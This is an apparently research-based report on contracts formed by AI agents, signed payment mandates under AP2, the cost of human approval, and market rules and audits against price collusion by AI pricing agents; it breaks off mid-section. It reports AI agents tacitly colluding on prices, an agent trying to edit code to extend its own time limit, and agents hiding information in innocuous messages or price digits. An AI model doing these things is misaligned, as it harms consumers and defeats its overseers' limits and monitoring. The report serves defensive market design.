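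UNCITRAL (2024), the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting for contracts made through automated systems. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, a court can't reject a contract merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. Without an agreed procedure, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to take such actions, even if the outcome was unexpected.

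According to UNCITRAL's official guide, who "uses" a system depends on facts such as who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If two shops rented their agents from the same software company, each shop would therefore normally be responsible for its own agent's deals. The agreed procedure can also be part of a platform's rules, so a market operator could require a mandate, a signed statement by a principal of what its agent may agree to, with limits and an expiry date. A deal would then bind a shop only if a valid mandate covered it.

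Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. For example, a wholesaler's agent might offer a shop's agent 1,000 chargers at $1 each instead of the usual $10, and the shop's agent might accept. Any shopkeeper would suspect an error, so the shop probably could not hold the wholesaler to the deal, though it probably could if the price were $9.40. It is harder to say what a shop "knows" when only its software has read the offer. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on this but left the question to judges.

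American law has accepted contracts between machines for much longer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. The Arizona Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts* adds that the ordinary law for that type of contract determines its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

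People disagree about whether this is enough. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and the law professor David Hoffman argue in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that contract law relies on human assent and notice and is not ready for agents. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming, but Regulation Meant for Humans Will Slow It* (2026) disagrees, citing a payments industry leader who told Congress that many existing principles, including authorisation, consent and liability, already apply. Both are partly right, because the statutes establish that agents can form a contract but help little when nobody can show what the principal authorised.

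Businesses can settle some of this by contract without waiting for new laws. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that firms or platforms could copy. In one version, a party whose agent makes an unexpected deal can accept or refuse it, but must promptly tell the other side. The owner in the charger example might be tempted to wait and see whether prices rise. In another version, the deal stands unless the owner objects promptly, which removes much of this temptation. That seems the better default for a marketplace. The draft dates from May 2026, and the European Law Institute had not yet approved it.

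### One purchase under a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed public design for mandates. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. With the donation, Google released version 0.2, which lets an agent buy something while its user is away. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would write standards for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both designs as a foundation to evaluate and develop further, so their details may change.

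AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes the example of a shopper who wants a pair of limited-edition gold trainers costing $199. If she is away when the agent buys them, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent tells the shopper what it thinks she wants and drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable goods and shops, and the payment mandate sets limits such as the maximum amount and which card to use.
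2. A trusted screen shows her both mandates. It runs ordinary code with no language model, so the agent cannot change what she sees. She confirms with a face scan, for instance, and the software signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, which stops other agents from using them. In the example, the checkout mandate expires after one hour.
3. The agent finds the trainers, and the shop sends a signed offer with the item, the price and the returns policy.
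4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this particular offer. They contain the offer's fingerprint, so nobody can swap in another price.
5. The company that holds the shopper's card details checks the payment against her limits and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The shop verifies the signatures, confirms that the fingerprint matches its offer, and tests the offer against her limits on goods and shops. If it is unsure whether the offer meets them, it can ask for the shopper herself to approve.
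7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

The shop normally doesn't see how much the shopper is willing to pay, because her spending limit is in the payment mandate. When agents bargain, a shop that knew her limit was $250 would have little reason to offer the trainers for $199. But AP2 lets one company take on several roles, so a shop that processes its own payments might see the limit.

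In a dispute, the two sides can combine the mandates and receipts. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires whoever examines them to recompute the fingerprints and check that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If the shop charged $219, the shopper can prove that the shop offered the trainers for $199. If she denies ordering anything, the shop can produce the mandate.

The evidence is weaker on whether the mandate reflected the user's wishes, because the agent drafted it. If she asked for running shoes but approved gold trainers without reading the screen carefully, all the documents will still be in order. AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign for the user, in which case the signature shows only that the company vouches for her consent. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the documents, and it leaves payment networks to decide who bears the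 loss.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that shops, card issuers and networks don't routinely tell each other what a consumer authorised, and that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing this information. Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still has to establish open standards for proving human authorisation.

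### Choosing the limits

AP2 can limit the shops, the goods, the amount of a payment, the total budget, the dates, and how often an agent may pay. For example, a mandate for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks does not allow an agent to buy both pairs of shoes, or shoes without socks. These limits suit purchases, so a marketplace would need its own kinds of limit for other agreements, such as sharing a delivery van. AP2 lets developers add new kinds as long as they specify how software should test them.

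An agent's spending authority needs a limit on the total as well as on each deal. An agent that may spend $500 per deal and makes 500 deals a day can commit its principal to $250,000. It can also get around the per-deal limit by splitting a $2,000 order into five orders of $400. Somebody other than the agent has to track the total. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing a one-off mandate unless it has a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed, but a faulty agent may ignore the rule.

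Agents sometimes work around limits that they can change. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent called the AI Scientist that tried to edit code to extend the time limit on its experiments when it should have shortened the experiment. The checks on a mandate should therefore run in ordinary code that the agent cannot change, as AP2 requires.

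A cautious principal could limit counterparties to sellers with a verified identity. The safest rule for subjects is to treat anything the mandate does not mention as forbidden. Duration involves a trade-off, because a mandate that lasts a week gives an agent time to wait for a better price but also gives a thief or a faulty agent longer to use it.

Agreements that renew automatically or that nobody can undo should go back to a person for approval, however small they are. Any agreement with a competitor should also need fresh approval, unless it falls within a standard scheme that the market operator has already examined.

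### Passing authority on and taking it back

An agent must not pass on more authority than it received, and checking each recipient's limit separately does not ensure this. Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 by Friday and gives three helpers $500 each. Each helper is within the original limit, but together they can spend $1,500. The agent has to divide the $1,000 among them, for example into $500, $300 and $200, which leaves it nothing to spend itself. It also must not let a helper spend after Friday, deal with sellers the principal did not list, or skip an approval the principal required.

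AP2's designers think it could support delegation between shopping agents, but they left this out of the current version. Booth and colleagues include delegation in NIST's questions to industry. They also ask how to give an agent as little authority as possible when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. One existing standard they are considering, Next Generation Access Control, has delegation built in.

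Withdrawing a mandate is difficult because a signed file remains valid wherever someone has a copy. The AP2 specification has no procedure for withdrawal and recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. A shop whose agent trades all day could have software renew a one-hour mandate automatically. The owner could then withdraw the mandate by stopping the renewals, but an agent that makes 500 deals in eight hours could still make about 60 more before the mandate ran out.

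A marketplace could act faster by keeping a list of withdrawn mandates that sellers must check before they accept a deal. Deals made before a withdrawal would stand, because the sellers relied on a valid mandate. Withdrawal would also have to cancel any authority the agent had given its helpers. If a principal only tells the agent to stop, sellers who don't know this may still be able to rely on the agent's apparent authority.

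### What approval costs

Approving 500 agreements a day at 30 seconds each would take a person four hours and ten minutes. Thirty seconds is also far too short to find out how an agent reached a deal. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading that log takes 29 minutes at 250 words a minute. Reading that much for each of the 500 agreements would take about 240 hours, a full day's work for 30 people.

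The alternatives are to approve only large deals or to review a random sample. In the table, 10 of the 500 deals are worth more than $1,000.

| Rule | Deals a person sees | Time for each | Total time per day | Chance of seeing a particular $50 deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything quickly | 500 | 30 seconds | 4 hours 10 minutes | 100% |
| Approve everything after reading the messages | 500 | 29 minutes | about 240 hours | 100% |
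| Approve deals above $1,000 | 10 | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0% |
| Review a random sample | 25 | 10 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes | 5% |

A reviewer could study a sample of 25 deals properly in the time it takes to glance at every deal. Sampling is good at finding repeated problems. If an agent makes one bad deal every day, the reviewer has a 64% chance of finding at least one of them within 20 working days. But by then the deals have taken effect, so sampling suits deals the firm can reverse or whose losses it can afford.

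Requiring human review only for agreements above a certain value protects a firm from large losses but is nearly useless against cartels. Two shops that agree to keep their prices above $19 don't pay each other anything, so no value threshold would trigger a review of their agreement.

Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how a quick approval can go wrong. They observed a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the scientists noticed the error only when they retraced the agent's steps.

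Someone approving an order for 500 chargers at $10 may find the price and quantity acceptable without knowing that the wholesaler gave a discount in return for a promise not to undercut another shop. Passi and Singh think companies often add confirmation prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. The approver then takes the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent. More reliable agents can make this worse, because people stop expecting mistakes.

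The researchers studied agents in only one lab and did not compare thresholds with samples, so their evidence is stronger against hasty approval than for any particular alternative. They did see one simple check work well. A scientist plotted a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate, to see whether the analysis still made sense. A marketplace could similarly show approvers how a price compares with last month's, whether the other party is a competitor, and whether the deal contains any promise beyond price, quantity and delivery.

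A firm could sensibly combine the methods by sending every agreement with a competitor and every large deal to a person, and reviewing a random sample of the rest. The reviewers also need enough time and the power to halt an agent.

### When the principals want a cartel

The main objection to requiring a principal's authority is that it protects the principal but not people left out of the agreement. Two charger shops could each sign a mandate that allows their agents to agree on a price of $19.20. The signatures would be valid and both owners would approve the deal, but the shopper who pays $4.50 more would have no say in it. Contract law alone does not fill this gap. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the rule on validity does not concern whether a message's content is lawful. The European draft clauses on attribution affect only the parties to the contract.

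Requiring a mandate at least forces an owner who wants a cartel to authorise it in writing or go around the system. Perhaps more often, an owner will sign an innocent mandate for buying and selling, and the agent will fix prices anyway. The shop should then be able to tell the other cartel member that the agreement does not bind it, but it should not be able to use a narrow mandate to escape liability to shoppers or a regulator. The Model Law supports this distinction. Its article on surprises limits only what the other party to the contract can rely on, and another article stops a party from escaping a legal duty solely because it used an automated system.

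One way to protect excluded parties is to forbid mandates for anything on the marketplace's list of prohibited conduct. If a mandate is a form with fixed fields, software can enforce much of this ban by leaving out any field for a rival's prices. Many countries' courts already refuse to enforce cartel agreements, so the ban mainly helps by blocking them sooner. But agents could disguise a forbidden term, for instance as a "quality standard" that no charger under $19 meets, or make the agreement elsewhere.

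Another approach comes from public procurement, where governments often ask firms bidding for a contract to declare that they set their bids independently. The US federal government has long used a Certificate of Independent Price Determination, in which a bidder certifies that it has not consulted or agreed with competitors about its price, how it calculates that price or whether it intends to bid. The bidder also certifies that it will not knowingly reveal its price to competitors before the buyer opens the bids. The declaration makes someone accountable for the claim, and the authorities may be able to punish a false statement as well as the bid-rigging, though they still have to prove that the statement was false.

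An owner who has not read an agent's messages cannot honestly sign such a declaration, so the rules should require owners to check the records first. The rules should also require bidders to name the model and pricing service they used. If five of six bidders rely on the same service, the buyer will want to know, even if the bidders never contacted each other. For shops that change prices hundreds of times a day, a monthly declaration is more realistic than one for every price.

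Declarations do not help against tacit collusion. In the auction experiment by Fish and colleagues, the owners of the low-bidding agents could all have truthfully declared that they had not consulted anyone.

The market operator could also notify the people an agreement affects. Before two lamp sellers begin sharing delivery, it could send a summary to a consumer organisation and the other sellers, and give them a week to object. The third seller, which stood to lose $81 a day by being left out, could ask to join. Individual shoppers are unlikely to read a notice about a $4.50 overcharge. But the two charger shops sell about 73 chargers a round at $19.20, so their customers together overpay by about $330 a round, which gives a consumer organisation more reason to investigate the agreement.

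Notices should leave out prices and sales figures, which would help rivals coordinate. They should also cover only lasting agreements between competitors, since nobody will read 500 a day. A secret cartel will not announce itself, so the operator could refuse to carry out unannounced agreements. That would stop a delivery scheme, which needs the depot's cooperation, but it would not stop two shops from keeping their prices at $19.20, because they don't need the marketplace's help.

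## Writing market and protocol rules that make collusion harder

Even when there is no agreement to block, the market operator still affects how long a high price can last, because it decides what the two charger shops can see of each other, how their agents may talk, and which chargers shoppers see first.

### What a cartel needs

A cartel needs a shared plan, such as a minimum price, and ways to detect and punish members who cheat. It also needs a barrier that stops newcomers from undercutting it. Idowu and colleagues add high stakes and weak outside monitoring to these conditions. Tacit collusion depends on the same conditions, though the plan may be just a price that the agents have drifted towards.

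Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a simple model of a shop's choice between keeping the high price and cutting it. With the $70 gain and the later losses of $117 a round from the charger market, the shop keeps the high price only if

δ ≥ 70 ÷ (70 + 117ρ)

where δ is what a dollar in the next round is worth to the shop today, and ρ is the chance that the rival notices the cut. If the rival always notices, a δ of just under 0.4 is enough to keep the price high. If it notices half the time, the shop needs a δ of about 0.55, and if it notices one time in ten, about 0.86. An operator can therefore weaken a cartel by making cheating harder to notice, more rewarding, or harder to punish.

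| Rule | What it takes away from a cartel |
|---|---|
| Fixed message formats | The shared plan |
| A mix of different AI systems | The shared plan |
| Sealed bids | Seeing a cheat in time to respond |
| Delayed or pooled market data | Seeing a cheat at all |
| Changing partners | Punishment |
| Showing shoppers the price cutters | Punishment |
| Easy entry | The barrier to newcomers |

### Forms instead of chat

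Fixed forms for offers make the record easier to read. If they replace free conversation altogether, they also leave an agent no field for proposing that both shops charge $19.20. Idowu and colleagues recommend limiting messages to what the task needs, because persistent chat and shared memory make it much easier for agents to form a plan.

A form also leaves less room for hidden messages. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to conceal it in a message about the weather. An order form has no field for such a message, but agents could still hide information in its numbers. The cents in a price can take 100 values, so each price could encode one letter of a word. If the marketplace rounds all prices to the nearest 50 cents, the cents can take only two values.

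The operator could also require every shop to tell its agent not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction for two agents running on GPT-5-mini, the average price fell to $10.44 on the charger's scale, barely above the $10 cost and well below the competitive price. Shops could hardly stay in business at that price, so the instruction would need rewording. The CMA suggests explicit anti-collusion constraints for businesses that use language models to set prices. But the requirement would be hard to enforce, because the operator can't see the agents' instructions and a shop earns more by leaving this one out.

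### How many agents, and how alike

Agents that reason the same way may find a shared plan more easily. Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents running on an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in the same simulated market as the chargers. In the basic version, two identical agents saw up to 100 rounds of their own results and each other's prices, and aimed for long-run profit. A run ended when all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran each version ten times. On the charger scale, the competitive price is about $14.70.

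| The two agents | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | $18.01 | 22% |
| One cares only about the current round | $16.19 | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's prices | $15.76 | 7% |
| One runs on a smaller model | $17.75 | 21% |
| One is a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $15.83 | 8% |
| One is a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $15.06 | 2% |

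The pairs with a Q-learning program never settled, so the figure for each is the lowest price in its final round. The language model kept trying to hold its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program did not respond.

Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a larger model with a smaller version of the same model didn't prevent collusion, though the agents took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model set a stable price and the smaller one learned to follow it. A marketplace therefore shouldn't count two sizes of the same model as diversity. The study did not pair language models from different companies, which is the mix a marketplace is most likely to have.

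They also varied the number of identical agents. Competition between five sellers should push the price lower than competition between two, but their percentages compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. This makes five sellers look almost competitive, at only 3% above that price. The table is based on a separate competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated with the demand formula from the charger market.

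| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that many sellers | Difference | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $18.01 | $14.73 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $20.00 | $13.70 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $16.32 | $13.31 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $15.14 | $13.12 | 15% | not within 1,000 |

The three agents charged exactly what a single owner of all three shops would charge. That price is also a round number, which may have helped them settle on it. Five agents never settled on a price, and even the lowest of their final prices, shown in the table, was 15% too high. More sellers do help buyers, but an operator should not assume that attracting a third seller has solved the problem.

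Results were worse with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Two identical agents running on it charged $23.12 on average, and hiding one agent's prices from the other only reduced the average to $20.87. Both averages are above the roughly $19.20 that a monopolist would charge. At $23.12, each shop would earn about $239 a round, hardly more than the $223 it earns under competition. Some of the excess therefore looks like poor pricing rather than successful collusion, though buyers pay it in either case.

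Real markets provide some support for diversity. Keppo and colleagues point out that in the study of German petrol stations, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. An operator could ask each shop which model or pricing service it uses and limit the share of a product's sellers that rely on the same one. Shops might object if the limit forced them to use their second choice, and those that want high prices have a reason to choose the same model as their rivals.

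### Sealed bids and changing partners

Suppose a shop asks two wholesalers to bid for an order of 500 chargers, which cost them $8 apiece to supply. The wholesalers have agreed that A will win at $12 and B will ask for $13. In an open auction, where each can see the other's offers, B gains nothing by cheating. If it offers $11.90, A offers $11.80 a moment later. With sealed bids, B can offer $11.90, win the order and earn $1,950 before A finds out. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer, who argues that open auctions are particularly vulnerable to collusion for this reason, and because bidders can use their offers to signal to each other.

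Sealed bids do less to prevent collusion when agents hold many small auctions, because a seller that undercuts the agreed price can be punished by the others in the next auction an hour later. If a buyer combines a month of daily charger orders into one, undercutting becomes about 30 times as profitable and the punishment is delayed by a month. However, the buyer then has to store the chargers, and small wholesalers may be unable to supply 15,000 at once.

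The operator can also choose the bidders for each auction at random. If it invites two of 20 wholesalers each time, a wholesaler that has just lost out to a cheat has only a 5% chance of facing that cheat again the next time it bids. With five bidders, the chance is 21%. Small groups make punishment harder but give the buyer fewer offers to choose from. Random selection does little if the victim can tell the other wholesalers whom to punish, so it works best when bidders' pseudonyms change.

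On a retail marketplace, every shop competes with every other all the time, so the operator can't shuffle them, but it can make it easy for new shops to join. If a third shop opens at $16.50 while the other two stay at $19.20, each of the old shops sells about 18 chargers a round instead of 37. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the French mobile phone market. Until 2012, three operators avoided offering cheap plans that would have taken customers from their expensive ones. When Free Mobile entered, all three launched low-cost brands to defend their market share.

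Entry helps only if the newcomer competes, but the third agent in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues instead joined the others at $20. Identity checks take newcomers time and money, so an operator that needs these checks should keep them cheap and process applications quickly.

### Showing shoppers the price cutters

Most shoppers look at the first few results, which gives the operator another way to reward a shop that cuts its price. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied two such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, both in theory and with Q-learning programs. The figures here come from their 2020 working paper of the same title.

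Under the simple rule, the marketplace shows shoppers only the cheapest product. If n sellers charge the same high price, each can expect 1/n of the total profit. A seller that slightly undercuts the others gets all of the profit for one round, then nothing if the others respond with all-out competition. Sellers can therefore sustain the high price if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Patient sellers can still collude, and shoppers have less choice.

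The dynamic rule makes it harder to punish a shop for cutting its price. The cheapest shop gets the top place and keeps it in the next round, as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set amount. Suppose this amount is $3 and a charger shop cuts its price to $16.50. Normally its rival could punish it by matching that price or dropping to the competitive price of $14.70. Under the dynamic rule, neither price would win back the top place. The rival would have to charge less than $13.50, which would hurt the rival too.

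Johnson and colleagues tested both rules with two sellers and averaged 1,000 runs for each setting. Consumer surplus here depends on choice as well as price.

| Market and rule | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Charger market, simple rule | −7% | −7% |
| Charger market, dynamic rule | −18% | +25% |
| Nearly identical products, simple rule | −8% | +35% |
| Nearly identical products, dynamic rule | −15% | +75% |

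In the charger market, the dynamic rule lowered the price from $16.82 to roughly $13.80, below what ordinary competition would achieve. The rule worked best when 96% of shoppers saw only the top product and the rest saw both. When all shoppers saw only the top product, the price rose sharply again, apparently because the shop without customers could no longer learn anything from changing its price. Surplus rose 50% when the programs kept track of which shop held the top place, so an operator should tell sellers how the rule works. The results also depended on how fast the programs learned. With the dynamic rule applied to 70% of shoppers, surplus rose in 68% of the settings the researchers tried in the charger market.

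These were Q-learning programs, and language model agents might respond differently. The dynamic rule also treats shops unequally, because one shop can keep the top place while a slightly cheaper rival stays hidden. The operator would have to count delivery charges as part of the price and watch for shops that lower quality to save money.

Not every operator will want the rule. In these experiments it reduced sales revenue per shopper, which would reduce the income of a marketplace that takes a percentage of sales. In the charger market, with the rule applied to 70% of shoppers, each 1% gain in consumer surplus would have to attract about 2% more shoppers for the marketplace to break even. For nearly identical products, 0.3% more shoppers would be enough. A marketplace that charges a fixed fee per sale has more to gain, because lower prices can increase the number of sales.

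Help from the platform operator can also leave consumers worse off. Hickok (2024) simulated a platform that used its private knowledge of demand to recommend prices to sellers' algorithms, and consumer surplus fell by 31%.

### When published prices help the sellers

In the early 1990s, Danish competition law relied on publishing prices to help buyers. Concrete makers had public list prices but gave individual customers large secret discounts, averaging 25–31% for the two grades that the authorities later studied. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants and publish them under each firm's name about once a quarter, hoping that builders would shop around.

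Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that prices rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. Around Aarhus, Denmark, they rose by 20–25% between April and July 1994, after the Council published the first figures. Firms' prices there had differed from the average by up to 30%, but soon differed by only 2–4%, and the largest discounts disappeared. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996.

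Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Construction was recovering, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices had hardly moved, and cement had become cheaper. The researchers acknowledge that they had no prices from before publication or from regions without it, so the case is strong but not conclusive.

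The figures were typically three months old when they appeared. Prices that old are of little use to a builder, but a rival can still use them to find out who has been giving discounts. In the charger example, a seller who secretly cuts its price gains $70 a round until the cut is discovered, then loses $117 a round during the price war. If the price war lasts three months, cheating pays only if the cut stays hidden for more than five months. Delaying data by a day or a week therefore does very little to stop collusion among sellers who think in months.

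Hiding prices may not work when there are only two sellers. If one charger shop cuts its price to $16.50, the other's sales fall from about 37 to 21, which is hard to miss unless demand varies a lot. Pooling data has a similar weakness. If the marketplace publishes an average price of $17.85 for two shops, the shop that charges $19.20 can work out that its rival charges $16.50. With ten shops, the same cut by one shop lowers the average by 27 cents, and the others can't tell which shop made it.

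### Auditors should see more than competitors

Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, explain that information helps firms to plan and buyers to choose, but can also raise prices by helping firms to collude. The model of Keppo and colleagues suggests a way to separate these effects. Collusion becomes easier as ρ, the probability that rivals notice a price cut, rises. Showing firms each other's discounts raises ρ, whereas showing the discounts to an auditor who keeps them confidential leaves ρ unchanged and makes the cartel more likely to be caught.

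An operator can therefore decide what information each party sees based on what that party needs it for. Shoppers need enough to choose a product, and auditors need everything. Competitors should get only the information they need in order to trade, plus any that nobody can hide from them.

| Information | Shoppers | Competing shops | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on the website | Yes | Yes, since they can look it up | Yes |
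| Discount for one buyer | That buyer only | No | Yes |
| Each shop's sales | No | Only as a total for many shops, months later | Yes |
| Losing bids in an auction | No | No | Yes |
| Future price | Only if the shop has to honour it | Only if the shop has to honour it | Yes |

Keeping bids secret makes it harder for outsiders to catch corrupt buyers, such as a purchasing manager who gives every order to a friend. If only the auditor sees the bids, the auditor has to check for corruption as well as collusion.

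### Two remedies for real firms

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) alleges that competing landlords sent the company private data every night about individual leases, including the actual rent and any discount. The software allegedly combined these data to recommend rents to all the landlords. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for such software. One of its executives said that if enough landlords used it, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

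RealPage and the government filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *DOJ Clamps Down on RealPage's Rent-Hiking Algorithm Shenanigans*, the software may not use private data from competing properties to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. The court had not yet approved the settlement when PolicyRisk wrote about it. The Justice Department says RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

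The settlement thus restricts both the data and what the software does with them. This is sensible, because a program can keep rents high without fresh data if its designers have made rent cuts difficult. The 12-month limit is also four times the delay in the Danish case. But a model trained on every landlord's old leases may still learn how landlords tend to respond to one another. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked why RealPage may still base its rent recommendations on some of the data that owners enter, and how much of that data it may use.

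Keppo and colleagues regard their experiment with unequal data as support for the government's theory, but the support is only indirect. They hid prices from one of two agents, whereas the settlement takes rivals' private data away from every landlord that uses the software.

In 2016, the European Commission dealt with a case in which container shipping companies had been publicly announcing price increases they were not bound to carry out. According to Idowu and colleagues, the Commission saw these announcements as a way to signal future prices to competitors. It imposed no fines, but the companies had to stop announcing non-binding price increases.

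Announcing a future price increase lets a company propose it to rivals without risking any customers. The company can go ahead if its rivals announce the same increase and back down if they don't. On an agent marketplace, a shop could do this by listing a higher price "from Monday" and changing it on Sunday if its rivals haven't followed. The operator could forbid shops from listing future prices or require shops to honour them, which would also make the listings useful to shoppers.

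### Signals that no message rule can stop

Agents can propose collusion through the prices themselves. A charger shop might raise its price from $14.70 to $19.20 for one minute at 3 a.m. to see whether its rival follows. If a round lasts an hour, the shop gives up about $104 of profit an hour while its rival stays at $14.70, so the signal costs less than $2. If the operator makes shops keep any increase for 24 hours, the same signal costs about $2,500. This rule deters signaling, but it also penalizes a shop that raises a price by mistake, and it prevents that shop from offering shoppers a better deal for a day.

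Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may also communicate through the timing or order of their actions, and that operators will have to revise their rules as agents find ways around them. They see no single design that suits every market. Hiding bids makes sense in an auction for chargers, but shoppers can't compare chargers without seeing the prices. Rules can also conflict. If agents can send only order forms, an agent that receives a proposal to fix prices can't report it, so the operator should give agents a way to make reports even when it restricts their other messages.

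A prudent market operator would introduce one rule at a time, on some products and not on others, and compare what buyers pay. This requires authority over the whole market, but on the open web a firm can restrict only its own agents.

### A separate channel for joint work

Strict message rules also block cooperation that everyone wants. In the lamp market, buyers gain $168 a day when the two firms share delivery and still compete, and the firms' agents can't arrange this with forms made for buying and selling. The operator could therefore keep the forms for trade and open a separate channel for joint work:

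1. A firm asks for a channel, stating its purpose and the other members. Software checks that the purpose is on the permitted list and that each firm has signed a mandate for it. A person reviews anything unusual.
2. Each firm appoints an agent that handles only delivery. It can't read the firm's prices or sales plans, or write to the memory that its pricing agent uses.
3. The delivery agents can discuss practical problems in ordinary language, such as a broken lift at the depot. The operator's relay identifies each sender and records every message in the append-only log.
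4. Each firm sends the number of parcels and their addresses to the delivery company, which plans the route. The other firm doesn't see them.
5. The only thing that leaves the channel for the firms' other systems is a form with collection times and the firm's own bill.
6. The channel closes on a set date, and the firms have to apply again if they want to continue.

If the firms split the cost of a van in proportion to their parcels, each can work out from its bill how many lamps the other has sold. A fixed charge per parcel avoids this, although the delivery company then bears the risk of a half-empty van.

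The operator can't see inside the firms, so it has to trust them to keep the delivery agent separate from the pricing agent, or send someone to check. A dishonest firm could pass on what its delivery agent has heard. But any proposal about prices would have to go through a recorded channel where prices shouldn't be discussed, and an auditor can look for it there far more easily than among millions of ordinary orders.

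## Auditing the records and establishing that agents colluded

Suppose both charger shops have charged $19.20 for three months, and a consumer organisation complains. The marketplace has every price, sale and message on file. An auditor who wants to know whether the agents colluded could go about it like this:

1. Estimate the prices that competition would have produced.
2. Run statistical tests on the actual prices and bids to pick out suspicious pairs of agents.
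3. Read those agents' messages.
4. Rerun the episode with the agents unable to communicate.
5. Have a person weigh the evidence and decide.

An auditor starts with the easiest and least intrusive steps, such as checking prices, which are mostly public. Reading the agents' messages comes later because the auditor needs a reason to open them.

### Baselines and screens

In the charger market, the competitive price of $14.70 follows from the demand curve. A real auditor doesn't know the curve and has to estimate the competitive price from similar products with many sellers, or from a period before the agents arrived. Both methods can mislead. For example, if the shops' managers were already colluding in the earlier period, the estimate will be too high and the agents will look innocent.

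A screen is a statistical test that flags patterns in prices, bids or messages that are unlikely without collusion. The price level alone makes a poor screen, since an expensive charger may cost more to supply. The auditor can learn more from how prices respond to a change in costs. Suppose the wholesaler raises its price from $10 to $11. With the demand curve used here, two competing shops would each add about 90 cents to their price, but a single owner of both would add only about 28 cents, because at $19.20 many shoppers are already close to buying nothing. Two agents that had settled on $19.20 might not change their price at all. A screen could therefore flag pairs of agents whose prices hardly respond to costs, though the auditor would have to work out the expected response for each product.

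The auditor can test bids in a similar way. After accounting for costs that all wholesalers share, such as the price of copper, honest bids should vary independently of one another. The economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye built a test on this idea in 2003. If wholesaler B bids exactly $1 more than wholesaler A on every order, large or small, B is probably not trying to win.

A cartel that knows the screen can add random variation to its bids to pass it, and an honest firm with unusual costs may fail it. In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) therefore consider "safe tests", which competing firms should pass almost regardless of their costs. These tests protect innocent firms but miss some cartels. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (2026) suggests examining the structure of the pricing algorithm instead, because ideas about collusion based on human behaviour may not fit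 algorithms. An auditor with access to the agent's setup could check, for instance, whether it reads rivals' prices and how fast it responds when they cut them.

### Why most flags are wrong

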